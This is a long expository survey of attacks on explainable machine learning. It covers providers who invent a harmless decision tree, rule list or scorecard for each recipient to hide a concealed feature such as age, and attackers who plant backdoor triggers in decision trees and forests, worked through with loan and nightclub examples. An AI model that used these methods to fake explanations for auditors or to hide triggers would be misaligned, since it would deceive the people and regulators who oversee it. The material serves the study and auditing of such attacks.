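# Attacks That Pair Chosen Decisions with Plausible but False Explanations

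## What it means for an explanation to be plausible but false

Banks, courts, employers and online platforms use machine-learning models to make or help make decisions about people, and many attach an explanation to the decision. The field of explainable artificial intelligence develops methods for producing those explanations, and some of its researchers study how the methods fail under attack. In one family of attacks, someone who controls or tampers with a model gets the decision they want and attaches an explanation that looks reasonable but hides the real cause. The provider is the party that runs the model and issues its decisions. The recipient is the person who gets a decision and its explanation, and in some places recipients have a legal claim to an explanation.

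The usual example is a loan refusal. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) imagine that a bank refuses Mr Smith a loan and tells him that his low income was relevant. They call this situation adversarial because he and the bank want different things. If he learned that the bank had discriminated against him, he could contest the refusal. The bank therefore gains nothing from a true explanation and has a reason to prefer one he cannot challenge. In debugging, by contrast, a developer and a colleague who inspect a faulty model both want to know what it really does.

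Suppose, using invented numbers, that Mr Smith is 63 and earns 28,000 euros a year. The bank's model returns a refusal for everyone who is over 60 or earns under 20,000. The stated reason, low income, sounds right because his income is modest and banks care about income. But a 40-year-old with the same income would have got the loan. Mr Smith might spend a year raising his pay, apply again at 64, and still be refused because of his age.

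*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) provides the standard terms. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its output. The bank's reason is plausible but unfaithful. "You are over 60" would be faithful, but Mr Smith would probably object to it. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when the stakes are legal, such as when a judge believes the reasons given for a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

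People cannot tell that a plausible explanation is false by reading it more carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it. Testing whether explanations improve people's work does not reveal false ones either. In their example, a tool highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when meaningful words were highlighted and would make better decisions, though those words had nothing to do with the model's output.

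Research on language models still relies on this distinction. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) accepts that a fluent rationale can be useful but denies that it identifies the source of a decision. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will ever find a strictly faithful one. But Mr Smith's bank did something worse than simplify when it replaced the input that decided his case with one that did not.

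### Models that double as their own explanation

A provider can avoid part of this difficulty by using an interpretable model, one whose own structure a person can read.

A decision tree is a branching series of tests. Each applicant starts at the top, follows the branches that match their record, and ends at a leaf that holds the decision. The bank's tree would begin with "over 60?", where a yes leads straight to refusal. A no leads to "income under 20,000?", which decides between refusal and approval. The applicant's path is the explanation, and Mr Smith's path has only one test, whether he is over 60.

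A rule list puts such logic in a fixed order: if the applicant is over 60, refuse; else if income is under 20,000, refuse; else approve. The first rule whose condition holds determines the decision. A reader has to keep the order in mind, because a refusal under the income rule also means the age rule did not apply.

The if-then rules in a decision set have no order, so a reader can understand one without reading the others. A default covers applicants who match none. But one applicant may match several rules that point to different decisions. The model then needs a tie-break, such as preferring the rule with the best record on past data, and a full explanation has to include that tie-break.

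A points-based scorecard adds up an applicant's points and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose an income of at least 20,000 earns 30 points, a clean repayment record earns 20, being over 60 deducts 40, and approval requires 40. Mr Smith is over 60, earns at least 20,000 and has never missed a payment, so he scores 10 and is refused. Without the deduction for age he would score 50 and get the loan. The explanation is the table of points and the threshold, and a reader can see from it which lines would have changed the outcome.

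In all these forms, a reader who has the model that actually made the decision can see the age rule. Mr Smith has only a letter. Even if the bank enclosed a drawing of a tree, he couldn't tell whether it was the tree the bank had used. Jacovi and Goldberg make the related point that the label "inherently interpretable" is a claim someone has to check. Their example is attention, a mechanism inside language models that researchers had treated as readable until later work cast doubt on it.

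### Surrogates, LIME and SHAP

Many models have no readable structure, so providers use post-hoc tools, separate programs that compute an explanation after the model has decided. In *SoK*, their 2024 survey of attacks on such tools, Noppel and Wressnegger point out that this separation means the explanation can differ from what the model computes, and that an attacker can exploit the difference to make the explanation inconsistent with the decision.

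A common way to explain a model is to fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to its outputs and show people the surrogate. Researchers grade a surrogate g by its fidelity to the original model f, which is the probability that both give the same decision, f(x) = g(x), for an input x drawn from a chosen set. The set may cover everyone or only cases close to one applicant.

High fidelity shows only that a surrogate's decisions match the model's. In a town where most people over 60 had low incomes and most younger people did not, a surrogate that used only income could agree with an age-based model in almost every case. Treating fidelity as faithfulness requires assuming that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg find that much of the literature relies on this assumption, and they leave open whether it is valid.

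LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a single decision by fitting a small surrogate model around it. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, describes how it works on a photograph. The tool divides the picture into patches, makes many copies with some patches greyed out, records the model's probability for each copy, and fits a linear model to the results. The weights of the linear model are the explanation. By default this takes about 2,000 queries. With a loan record, the tool varies age, income and the other entries instead. Copies of Mr Smith's record with an age below 60 would mostly be approved, while small changes to his income would make no difference, so a run that hasn't been tampered with should put nearly all the weight on age. The method's weakness is that many of the copies resemble no real photograph or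 applicant, and Noppel considers the model's responses to them unreliable.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides the credit for an output among the inputs. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, trace it to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group of players achieves together. The tool reveals the inputs one at a time, measures how much each changes the expected output, and averages the changes over every possible order. Suppose one in five of the bank's applicants is over 60, one in eight earns under 20,000, and age and income are unrelated. The overall chance of refusal is then 30 percent. Knowing only Mr Smith's income lowers it to 20 percent, and knowing his age raises it to 100. Age therefore adds 70 points if it is revealed first and 80 if it is revealed second, so its contribution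 is 75. Income subtracts 10 points if it is revealed first and changes nothing if it is revealed second, so its contribution is minus 5. The two contributions sum to 70, the difference between the average applicant's 30 percent and Mr Smith's 100. His income, the bank's stated reason for refusing him, counted slightly in his favour. With many inputs there are too many orders to try, so practical versions estimate the result.

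### The attack and who carries it out

These attacks must produce both the decision the attacker wants and an explanation the recipient accepts.

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, describe what accepting an explanation involves. They divide a model's inputs into those the provider is willing to name, here called permitted features, and those it does not want to admit using, here called concealed features. The provider may conceal a feature for legal reasons, as with age or sex, or for commercial ones, such as protecting a trade secret, avoiding bad press, or stopping applicants from gaming the system. A recipient can check whether an explanation fits his own record and whether it fits the decision. Mr Smith can confirm both, since he does earn 28,000 and a low income goes with refusal rather than approval. He cannot check whether an income of 28,000 leads to refusal in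 general, because he would need other people's records.

Their analogy is a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for the colour of their skin. He will not admit to a criminal offence, so he gives each person another reason they are likely to believe. That person can judge only whether the reason fits their own case.

The bouncer stands for a dishonest provider that wants to keep its decision rule and hide it. Such a provider doesn't need to break into the system, because it already runs the model, chooses the explanation tool and writes the letter. Noppel and Wressnegger class control over the whole system as the strongest capability an attacker can have. The provider deceives the recipient and any auditor, meaning a regulator, researcher or campaign group that tests the model from outside. It can do this by inventing a harmless model for each request and explaining that model instead,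 which Le Merrer and Trédan call a public relations attack.

An outsider, by contrast, wants someone else's model to give a wrong output with a normal-looking explanation, so that nobody investigates. He may alter an input, or tamper with the model or its training data. In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018), the attacker slightly changes an image so that the classifier assigns it to a class he chose. He is assumed to have full knowledge of both the classifier and the explanation tool, which favors him. The victims of an outsider's attack include the provider and any expert who relies on the explanation to catch mistakes.

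An outside attacker who wants the explanation to look normal can either keep the one that the unaltered input would have produced or produce a new one that supports the wrong output. In *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021) warn that the original explanation may no longer fit the decision, and an observer could notice the mismatch. An explanation that supports the wrong output avoids this and can increase confidence in the error. Which explanations people will believe depends on what they know. A loan applicant who does not know the bank's criteria may believe almost any explanation, whereas Vadillo and colleagues think an expert will be fooled only when the case is ambiguous.

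Many related papers study attacks that change only the explanation. For example, an attacker alters a photograph of a dog so that the model still outputs "dog" but the explanation highlights an irrelevant region. Such attacks can do serious harm. Vadillo and colleagues describe a loan applicant who is correctly refused but given the wrong reason, and so can't fix the real deficiency. But these attacks fail the first requirement, because the attacker doesn't obtain a decision he wanted.

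The boundary is blurry because the usual classification sorts attacks by what they alter. Noppel distinguishes attacks that preserve the prediction, attacks that preserve the explanation, and dual attacks, which change both. A bank that keeps its age rule and falsifies only the letter would count as preserving the prediction, as would the prankster with the dog, even though the bank, unlike the prankster, chose the prediction it preserved.

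### The Facebook ad study

Early evidence from a real service came from Facebook, which had put a "Why am I seeing this?" button beside its ads. In 2018, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues tested the button's explanations in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*. They wrote a browser extension, which 35 colleagues and relatives installed, and used it to collect 26,173 ads with their explanations. Only the advertisers knew whom they had targeted, so this collection alone could not show whether the explanations were accurate. The team therefore ran 135 ad campaigns of its own for holidays in Saarbrücken and Nice, and 96 of them reached at least one volunteer.

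In 79 experiments, the researchers targeted ads at people who had two or three attributes. Facebook's explanations never showed more than one of them. When two attributes were of the same type, all 52 explanations the researchers collected showed the more common one. For example, when an ad targeted people interested in both video games and photography, Facebook gave only "video games" as the reason. The researchers could not prove that Facebook followed this rule. If it did, an advertiser could hide a sensitive criterion by adding one that nearly everybody meets, such as using Facebook on a mobile device.

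Some explanations also included targeting criteria the advertiser had never specified. In 65 experiments the team specified no location, yet every time Facebook told the user that the advertiser may want to reach people who lived in or near the user's current location. Andreou and colleagues call these explanations misleading rather than incorrect because Facebook hedged them with "may".

Only 14 volunteers received the test ads, too few to show how often such failures occur across Facebook but enough to show that they do, since one counterexample refutes a claim of completeness. The sample does not show an attack. Andreou and colleagues say they do not believe Facebook was misleading people on purpose, and they warned about abuse by advertisers rather than by the platform. Le Merrer and Trédan asked whether a platform that did intend to deceive could manage it under much stricter conditions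 than Facebook's, with an explanation for every decision that is as complete as possible and always consistent with the outcome.

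## Inventing a harmless decision tree for each answer

Le Merrer and Trédan found that a provider can hide its use of any feature, even if it has to explain every decision fully and consistently. In the public relations attack, the provider makes up a new model for each person who asks, one that reaches the same decision by acceptable means, and explains that model instead.

A provider could instead write a false sentence directly, but Le Merrer and Trédan thought this would be hard to automate while keeping every sentence convincing. If the provider invents a model, an ordinary explanation tool can write the explanation. In a later set of slides, *Antagonistic audits of AIs*, Le Merrer describes the trick as generating a legitimate classifier on the fly. He contrasts it with the openness of 1983, when an airline president named Crandall asked the US Congress why anyone would build an expensive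 algorithm if they couldn't bias it in their own favour. Regulators outlawed that kind of bias in airline booking screens the next year, and a company that wants to do the same thing today needs a false explanation to hide it.

### What the recipient can check

Each input is x = (p, q), where p holds the permitted features and q the concealed ones. For Mr Smith's bank, p is his income and repayment record and q is his age. The real model C returns one of two decisions. A model is legitimate if changing the concealed features never changes its decision, which for C would mean that C(p, q) = C(p, q′) for every p, q and q′. The bank's real model is not legitimate, because Mr Smith would get his loan if he were 40.

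Le Merrer and Trédan also adopt a demanding definition of an explanation. A statement a explains a decision b only if a implies b, meaning that everyone of whom a is true gets decision b. Explanations of this kind would settle the question of discrimination. If a names only permitted features and really does imply b, then the concealed features made no difference in that case. (They set aside proxies, such as a postcode that stands in for ethnicity.)

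The implication covers other people, whose records the recipient can't see. Like Mr Smith, she can check only whether the explanation fits her own case and whether it fits the decision.

To pass both checks, the provider first computes the real decision C(x). It then looks for an invented model C′ with two properties:

- coherence: C′(x) = C(x), so the invented model gives this recipient her real decision;
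- legitimacy: C′ makes no use of the concealed features.

The provider runs its explanation tool on C′ and sends the recipient the result together with C(x). The explanation fits her case because the tool used her own record, and it fits the decision because C′ meets the coherence condition. It leaves out the concealed features because C′ also meets the legitimacy condition.

### Why a suitable model always exists

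The provider can always find such a model by singling out one record. If the provider refused an applicant whose permitted features are p, C′ can refuse the record p and approve every other record. If the provider approved her, C′ can do the reverse. Either way, C′ reads only permitted features and gives her the decision she actually got.

Mr Smith's bank could use the model "refuse anyone who earns exactly 28,000 euros and has never missed a payment, and approve everyone else". Le Merrer and Trédan admit that the matching explanation would be something like "because it is specifically you", which might not fit any normal explanation format. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) describes the same degenerate case, in which an explanation that covers only a single point can match the model perfectly but is worthless. A model that gives everybody the recipient's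 own decision would also satisfy both conditions, and is no more persuasive.

Half of all legitimate models agree with the recipient's decision. If n different permitted records are possible, there are 2ⁿ legitimate models, because each model assigns one of two decisions to every record. Swapping all of a model's approvals and refusals produces another legitimate model that gives the recipient the opposite decision. Swapping again restores the original, so each model that agrees with her decision is paired with exactly one that disagrees.

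With two yes-or-no permitted features, for example, there are 4 possible records and 16 legitimate models, and 8 of those models fit whatever decision a given person received. A provider that could draw legitimate models at random would need two draws on average to find one that fits. If there were k possible decisions instead of two, one legitimate model in k would fit.

Most of these models are lookup tables with no readable pattern, but the swapping argument also works for small, readable models. Swapping the decisions at the leaves of a decision tree gives another tree of the same size, so half of all legitimate trees with at most three tests qualify too. The argument fails if the models must also be believable. For example, if a bank may only use models in which a higher income never hurts an applicant, swapping the decisions in one of them usually produces a model in which it does,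 which the bank may not use. The count therefore shows that many readable models qualify, but not how many of them are believable.

A single explanation therefore cannot expose the attack. An honest provider that really uses C′ would send this recipient the same decision and explanation, so any test that flags the dishonest provider would also flag the honest one. Le Merrer and Trédan define the bouncer problem as using a given number of requests, each returning a decision and an explanation, to decide whether a model uses concealed features. This problem cannot be solved with a single request.

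They present this as a formal proof of why nobody can trust Facebook's ad explanations. It proves that a user can't verify such an explanation from a single example, but not that Facebook made anything up. The proof applies to any kind of model because it doesn't depend on how C works internally. But it assumes that the recipient knows only her own record, decision and explanation, which isn't true of someone who has seen the bank approve her neighbour.

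### The nightclub tree

A provider that wants a presentable explanation can build C′ from its real model. Le Merrer and Trédan show how to do this for decision trees, which they chose partly because researchers widely accept a path through a tree as an explanation. In their example, a nightclub decides whom to admit based on disguises, pink socks and age, and conceals its use of age.

```
THE REAL TREE
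disguised?
  yes: under 60?
         yes: enter
         no:  refuse
  no:  pink socks?
         yes: enter
         no:  refuse
```

The club runs the following steps for each visitor:

1. Run the real tree and note the decision.
2. Make a copy of the tree.
3. Wherever the copy tests a permitted feature, keep the test.
4. Wherever it tests a concealed feature, delete the test and the branch that does not match this visitor. Move the matching branch up into the gap.
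5. Read out the visitor's path through the copy as the explanation.

For a disguised visitor aged 62, the real tree tests whether she is disguised, then whether she is under 60, and reaches a refusal. The copy keeps the disguise test, because disguises are a permitted topic, and removes the age test. The refusal from the age test's "no" branch, which matches her age, moves up to directly under "disguised". The pink socks test stays where it was.

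```
TREE FOR VISITORS OF 60 AND OVER
disguised?
  yes: refuse
  no:  pink socks?
         yes: enter
         no:  refuse
```

Her path now has one step, and the bouncer tells her she can't come in because the club does not admit disguised people. An honest bouncer would have told her that the club does not admit disguised people over 60.

Then a disguised visitor of 49 arrives. This time the "yes" branch of the age test matches, and it leads to the dance floor.

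```
TREE FOR VISITORS UNDER 60
disguised?
  yes: enter
  no:  pink socks?
         yes: enter
         no:  refuse
```

The bouncer tells him he can come in because the club allows disguised people. Each visitor has heard a simple rule that fits their own case, but the two rules contradict each other.

The visitor's decision stays the same because the invented tree behaves exactly like the real tree with the concealed features fixed at her own values, q. In symbols, C′(p′) = C(p′, q) for every permitted record p′. Setting p′ to the visitor's own p gives C(p, q), her real decision. The invented tree is also right about everybody who shares her concealed features. If the woman of 62 brings ten friends of her own age, in any mixture of disguises and socks, the tree she was shown will predict all their decisions correctly, and it can be wrong only about younger people.

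The construction takes little computation because the algorithm only prunes. A full tree over d yes-or-no features could have around 2ᵈ nodes, but real trees are seldom that big. The invented tree depends only on the visitor's answers to the concealed tests, so the club can prepare both versions in advance and pick the right one at the door.

Each part of the woman's explanation is also true. She was disguised, and the tree did test for that. The explanation is false only because it implies that a disguise is enough to keep a person out. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines a measure of this called sufficiency, which is the probability that a random person to whom the stated reason applies gets the same decision as the person who was given that reason.

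Suppose 100 people come to the club. Twenty are disguised, 20 are undisguised and wear pink socks, and 60 are undisguised and wear other socks. A quarter of each group is 60 or over. The club refuses 5 of the disguised visitors and admits the other 15. The explanation given to the woman of 62 has a sufficiency of 25 percent, because only a quarter of the people it describes are refused. The explanation given to the man of 49 has a sufficiency of 75 percent. The explanations given to undisguised visitors cite their socks and have a sufficiency of 100 percent, because age plays no part in those decisions.

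Averaged over the whole crowd, sufficiency is 92.5 percent. That would look respectable to a regulator, even though the club has misled all the older disguised visitors, the only people it discriminates against. Dasgupta and colleagues also define consistency, which requires that people who receive the same explanation get the same decision. If the bouncer's whole sentence counts as the explanation, the club is perfectly consistent, because it refuses everyone who hears that it does not admit disguised people. The claim is false because the club does admit other disguised people, who hear a different explanation.

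### Two versions of the algorithm

The steps above leave the permitted tests unchanged, following the figure and the proof in Le Merrer and Trédan's paper. At each permitted test, the algorithm printed there instead replaces the branch the visitor did not take with a dummy leaf that holds the opposite of her decision. The text next to the algorithm also describes these dummy leaves. But the proof relies on C′(p′) = C(p′, q) for every p′, which holds only if those branches stay, and the figure shows the pink socks test intact in both trees.

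With dummy leaves, the woman of 62 gets this:

```
DISGUISED VISITOR OF 62, DUMMY VERSION
disguised?
  yes: refuse
  no:  enter
```

The man of 49 gets the opposite tree, which admits disguised people and refuses everyone else. Both trees are legitimate, and each gives the right decision for its visitor because the dummy leaves are not on that visitor's path. So the printed algorithm does carry out the attack, but it produces more false claims about other people. The table shows the results of running the four invented trees on the crowd of 100.

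| Visitors | Real tree | For age 62, branches kept | For age 62, dummy leaves | For age 49, branches kept | For age 49, dummy leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 disguised, under 60 | enter | refuse | refuse | enter | enter |
| 5 disguised, 60 or over | refuse | refuse | refuse | enter | enter |
| 20 undisguised, pink socks | enter | enter | enter | enter | refuse |
| 60 undisguised, other socks | refuse | refuse | enter | refuse | refuse |
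| **Wrong decisions** | **0** | **15** | **75** | **5** | **25** |

The woman's dummy tree is wrong about three visitors in four. Most of those errors have to do with socks rather than age, because the dummy leaf removed the club's presentable sock rule. Her friends can therefore show that the tree is false, since it would admit an undisguised woman of 62 in white socks, whom the club refuses.

Dummy leaves sometimes produce fewer wrong decisions than keeping the branches. This can happen when the branch that the visitor did not take contains a concealed test. To keep that branch, the club has to guess the test's result from her own features, and a dummy leaf may happen to be a better guess. For an undisguised visitor of 62 in white socks, the tree that keeps its branches is wrong about the 15 younger people in disguise, while the dummy tree admits everyone in disguise and is wrong about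 only 5. Over the whole crowd, however, the average invented tree makes 7.5 wrong decisions if the club keeps the branches and 13.5 if it uses dummy leaves.

The choice between keeping the branches and using dummy leaves matters when the provider hands over the whole tree or lets a tool such as LIME query it. If the bouncer reads out only the visitor's path, both versions produce the same sentence. A provider that keeps the branches makes fewer mistakes but discloses all of its permitted tests. A provider worried about trade secrets might prefer dummy leaves, which reveal only the tests on the recipient's own path.

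The printed version also has a smaller error that a programmer would need to fix. Its loop goes through every test in the tree, including those the visitor never reached, and when it deletes a concealed test, it always reattaches the remainder to the branch the visitor took. For example, the club admits an undisguised woman of 62 in pink socks, who never reaches the age test. Read literally, the loop would still delete that test and paste its "refuse" leaf over her branch, so the invented tree would refuse her. Running the loop only over the tests on her path avoids this. Le Merrer and Trédan probably meant this, since their text describes joining the tests before and after the deleted one.

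### When the concealed feature is the only reason

The algorithm can only delete reasons. Le Merrer and Trédan consider the extreme case of a club whose tree has a single test: men enter and women do not. Deleting that test leaves only the decision, so the club tells men "We always let everyone in" and women "We never let anyone in". A woman who can hear men talking inside won't believe this. If men and women turn up equally often, a random pair of visitors has a one in two chance of being a man and a woman, whose explanations contradict each other. Le Merrer and Trédan think it unlikely that anyone would put such a model into production.

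But a less crude tree can cause the same problem for some of its recipients. Mr Smith's bank has a tree that also tests income, and the algorithm works well for applicants under 60. It fails for Mr Smith because the tree first tests whether the applicant is over 60, and his path ends there in a refusal. Deleting that test leaves a tree that refuses everyone.

To tell Mr Smith that his income is too low, the bank has to make up a test, such as "refuse if income is under 30,000; otherwise approve". This model is coherent, because it also refuses Mr Smith, who earns 28,000, and legitimate, because it ignores age. The general attack allows it, though the tree algorithm would never produce it. The nightclub named a test that it had really applied, but the bank doesn't use the 30,000 threshold at all, since it would lend to a 40-year-old who earns 25,000.

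### Rule lists and scorecards

Le Merrer and Trédan apply their algorithm only to trees, but freezing the concealed features at the recipient's own values can also be applied to other interpretable models. The two adaptations below are illustrations that do not come from their paper. They use models that predict whether people will be arrested again, which the researchers who built them published in full. The deception is imaginary.

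*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* presents a method, called CORELS, that searches for the best short rule list for a set of data. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) includes this list for predicting reoffending within two years:

```
if more than 3 prior convictions:                yes
else if under 25 and 2 or 3 prior convictions:   yes
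else:                                            no
```

Suppose a court used the list and wanted to conceal the role of age. For each defendant, it would check every condition about age. If a condition is true of him, the court would delete it and keep the rest of the rule. If it is false, the rule can't apply to him, so the court would delete the whole rule.

A 22-year-old defendant would then see a list that predicts reoffending for anyone with two or more prior convictions. A 40-year-old would see one that predicts it only for people with more than three. If both men have two convictions, the court can tell the younger one that this makes him high-risk and the older one that two are too few to make him high-risk. Neither list mentions age, and each is accurate for everyone on the same side of 25 as the defendant who sees it.

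This method can't produce a plausible explanation for some rule lists. One list in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), also made with CORELS, begins with a rule that predicts arrest for any man aged 18 to 20. The later rules use prior offences, and one of them also uses age. Suppose the court wants to conceal both age and sex. Both conditions in the first rule are true for a man of 19, so the court deletes them, and the rule then predicts arrest for everyone. If he has no prior offences, the court can't make the rule plausible by adding a made-up threshold, as the bank did with Mr Smith. The only permitted feature left is the number of prior offences, and a sensible model would never treat more offences as a sign of lower risk. If it predicts arrest for someone with none, it must also make the absurd prediction that everyone will be arrested.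 Many other models that use only permitted features fit his decision, but they all treat more offences as a sign of lower risk for some people.

Scorecards are easier to falsify, because the provider can move the points for the concealed feature into the threshold. Suppose a card adds the points for permitted features, P, to the points for the concealed feature, Q, and predicts arrest when P + Q > t. Q is fixed for any one person, so this is the same as P > t − Q. The invented card shows only the permitted features and uses t − Q as its threshold.

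Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, built such a card from the records of 33,796 people released from US prisons in 1994. It predicts arrest for any offence within three years if the score is above 1, and it has five lines:

- aged 18 to 24 at release: 2 points
- five or more prior arrests: 2 points
- a prior arrest for a misdemeanour: 1 point
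- no prior arrests: −1 point
- aged 40 or over at release: −1 point

Removing the two lines about age produces three different cards.

| Age at release | Threshold on the invented card | Who is above it |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 24 | −1 | anyone with a prior arrest |
| 25 to 39 | 1 | anyone with five or more prior arrests |
| 40 or over | 2 | anyone with five or more prior arrests, including one for a misdemeanour |

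A man with three prior arrests, one of them for a misdemeanour, has 1 permitted point. That puts him above the threshold on his card if he is 22, but not if he is 35. Each card looks complete, and its arithmetic works for the person holding it. The middle card is exactly right for everyone aged 25 to 39, who made up about 59 percent of the prisoners in Zeng and colleagues' data. A reader has little reason to find one threshold stranger than another, since the numbers on a scorecard have no natural scale.

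The trick can be detected when the concealed feature carries too many points. Mr Smith's bank might use a scorecard that awarded 30 points for a sufficient income and 20 for a clean repayment record, deducted 40 for being over 60, and required 40 for approval. Moving the deduction into the threshold raises it from 40 to 80, but the permitted lines add up to only 50, so no applicant could ever pass. Mr Smith can notice this by adding up the points on the card, without any information about other people. To avoid this, the bank would have to change the points themselves, for instance by awarding the income points only above 30,000 euros and requiring 50 points in total. Mr Smith would then have 20 points, and the card would look passable.

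### What the attack depends on

Le Merrer and Trédan acknowledge that an explanation can be coherent and legitimate without making sense. They expect an explanation from an invented tree to be about as credible as one from the real tree, because the invented tree is a trimmed copy of the real one. The exception is when the real tree relied so heavily on concealed features that little remains after trimming. They add that a senseless explanation might help someone detect the attack. Dasgupta and colleagues leave plausibility out of their measures because it depends on how people think.

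In practice this makes the attack weakest against the people with the best records. The bank can tell a 63-year-old who earns 28,000 euros that it wanted 30,000, but it would struggle to tell one who earns 400,000 and has never missed a payment that he earns too little. It could still invent a model that rejects him, but only by setting a ridiculous threshold or counting something against him that ought to count in his favour. A provider with hundreds of permitted features is more likely than one with two to find something about him that sounds like a drawback.

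Vague letters also help the provider. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rules on credit refusals, *Interp 9*, requires a lender's reasons to accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored, so a bank that invented a reason would be breaking the rule. But the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and may write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". An applicant who receives only the name of a factor has no threshold to compare with his own record, so he can hardly tell whether the reason makes sense. European law is less clear about accuracy. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* pointed out that it is uncertain whether the explanations required by the EU's data protection regulation must be accurate, complete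 or faithful to the model.

The attack also needs a provider that never has to commit to one model. Suppose the nightclub had to post a single legitimate tree on its door. If it posted the tree for older visitors, it would contradict that tree whenever it admitted a younger person in disguise, which happens 15 times in the crowd of 100. If it posted the tree for younger visitors, there would be 5 contradictions. No legitimate tree would match every decision. If one did, changing a concealed feature would never change the real decision either, and the provider would have nothing to hide. A provider bound to one model must therefore stop using the concealed feature or accept some disagreements between that model and its real decisions. LaundryML, an earlier method for building flattering surrogates, allows some disagreements.

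A provider that is not bound still produces contradictions, because any model that uses a concealed feature treats some pair of people differently even though they match on everything else. At the club, such an incoherent pair could be two visitors aged 49 and 62 with the same disguise and the same white socks. They would have to find each other to notice the contradiction, and Le Merrer and Trédan's experiment on German credit records suggests that finding such a pair can take hundreds of attempts. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) still lists fair-looking explanations for unfair decisions among the ways a platform can defeat an audit.

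Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg note that if providers had to publish their models in full, users and regulators could check each explanation against the model. They expect companies to resist, since the models are often valuable property. There would also have to be a way to confirm that the published model is the one making the decisions. Otherwise the nightclub could post its tree for younger visitors on the door and still turn away disguised people over 60, who would each have to persuade someone that the bouncer had not followed the posted tree.

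## Hidden rules planted in trees, prototype networks and concept models

The nightclub shows each visitor an invented tree and leaves its real one unchanged. An attacker can instead alter the model that makes the decisions by planting a backdoor, a rule that produces the output he wants whenever the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. All other inputs get their usual decisions. A dishonest provider could plant a backdoor. So could an employee, a contractor hired to train the model, or anyone able to slip records into the training data, in which case the provider is also a victim.

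A rule is hard to hide in a small decision tree because people can read the whole tree, but it is much easier to hide in a forest of trees or in the neural networks that researchers describe as interpretable.

### Planting a rule in one tree

Huang, Zhao and Huang (2020), in *Embedding and Extraction of Knowledge in Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, worked out how to plant rules of the form "if these features lie in these ranges, give this output". One of their examples concerns a model that reads handwritten digits: if four particular pixels near the bottom right corner are white, the answer is 8. They set three requirements:

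- preservation: the altered model is about as accurate as before on ordinary inputs;
- verifiability: it gives the chosen output for every input that carries the trigger;
- stealthiness: it is hard to tell apart from the original.

The first two are also useful for honest purposes, such as adding a doctor's knowledge to a model trained on too few patients, but only an attacker needs the third.

Suppose an employee of Mr Smith's bank wants loans for friends whom the bank would refuse. As the trigger he picks something they can all produce, a request for exactly 7,777 euros. The bank's tree tests only age and income, never the size of the loan, so a friend could end up on any of its three paths. One of them already ends in approval. The employee inserts a new test on the other two:

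```
over 60?
  yes: asks for exactly 7,777 euros?
         yes: approve
         no:  refuse
  no:  income under 20,000?
         yes: asks for exactly 7,777 euros?
                yes: approve
                no:  refuse
         no:  approve
```

Trees usually compare numbers with thresholds, so each new line stands for two tests, such as "at most 7,776.50?" and "at most 7,777.50?". This makes the tree at most two levels deeper.

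Huang and colleagues' algorithm does the same job on trees with thousands of paths. It starts at the end of a path that gives triggered inputs the wrong output, and climbs towards the root as long as every path through the current point needs the same correction. It then inserts the test at a random point among those it passed. One insertion high in the tree can correct hundreds of paths. In a forest trained on handwritten digits, the average tree had 2,401 paths that needed correcting, and about three insertions per tree corrected them all.

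An attacker who can't edit the saved tree can try to get the same result through the training data. He lists the paths in the trained tree that need correcting. For each path, he copies a training record that follows it, gives the copy the trigger and the output he wants, and adds it to the data. He then has the tree retrained and repeats the process until no such paths remain. Unlike editing the tree, this method doesn't guarantee that the rule works, because each round of training can change the shape of the whole tree.

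The two methods leave different traces. Huang and colleagues demonstrate them on a small tree that identifies irises from four measurements, planting the rule that a flower with sepals 2.5 cm wide and petals 0.7 cm wide is of the species versicolor. Editing changes only the two of the tree's eight paths that need correcting, and a reader would find tests there that single out a very narrow range of values. Retraining changes the tree from the top, replacing the first test, whether the petals are at most 2.6 cm long, with whether they are at most 0.65 cm wide. The new threshold is just below the planted value of 0.7, but it does not look odd. No separate line in the tree states the planted rule, so a reader would discover it only by working out how the tree classifies a flower whose petals are 0.7 cm wide.

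In the bank's edited tree, by contrast, the rule is visible. The employee's 63-year-old friend gets his loan, and his path through the tree shows that he was approved because he is over 60 and asked for exactly 7,777 euros. The employee has the decision he wanted but not a plausible explanation for it, so he depends on nobody reading the path. He could choose a trigger that sounds like a good reason, such as ten years with the same employer. But many strangers would also meet that condition, and the bank would start to notice the loans it should have refused.

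### Spreading the rule through a forest

A random forest consists of many decision trees, often hundreds, that each vote on the output. The attacker can control the result by altering only a bare majority of them, which is 101 trees in a forest of 200. Huang and colleagues also give each altered tree only part of the trigger. Suppose the trigger has three conditions and the employee plants each one in about a third of the 101 trees. A friend who meets all three conditions gets all 101 votes, whatever the other 99 trees decide. A stranger who happens to meet one condition changes at most 34 votes, which matters only if the vote was already fairly close.

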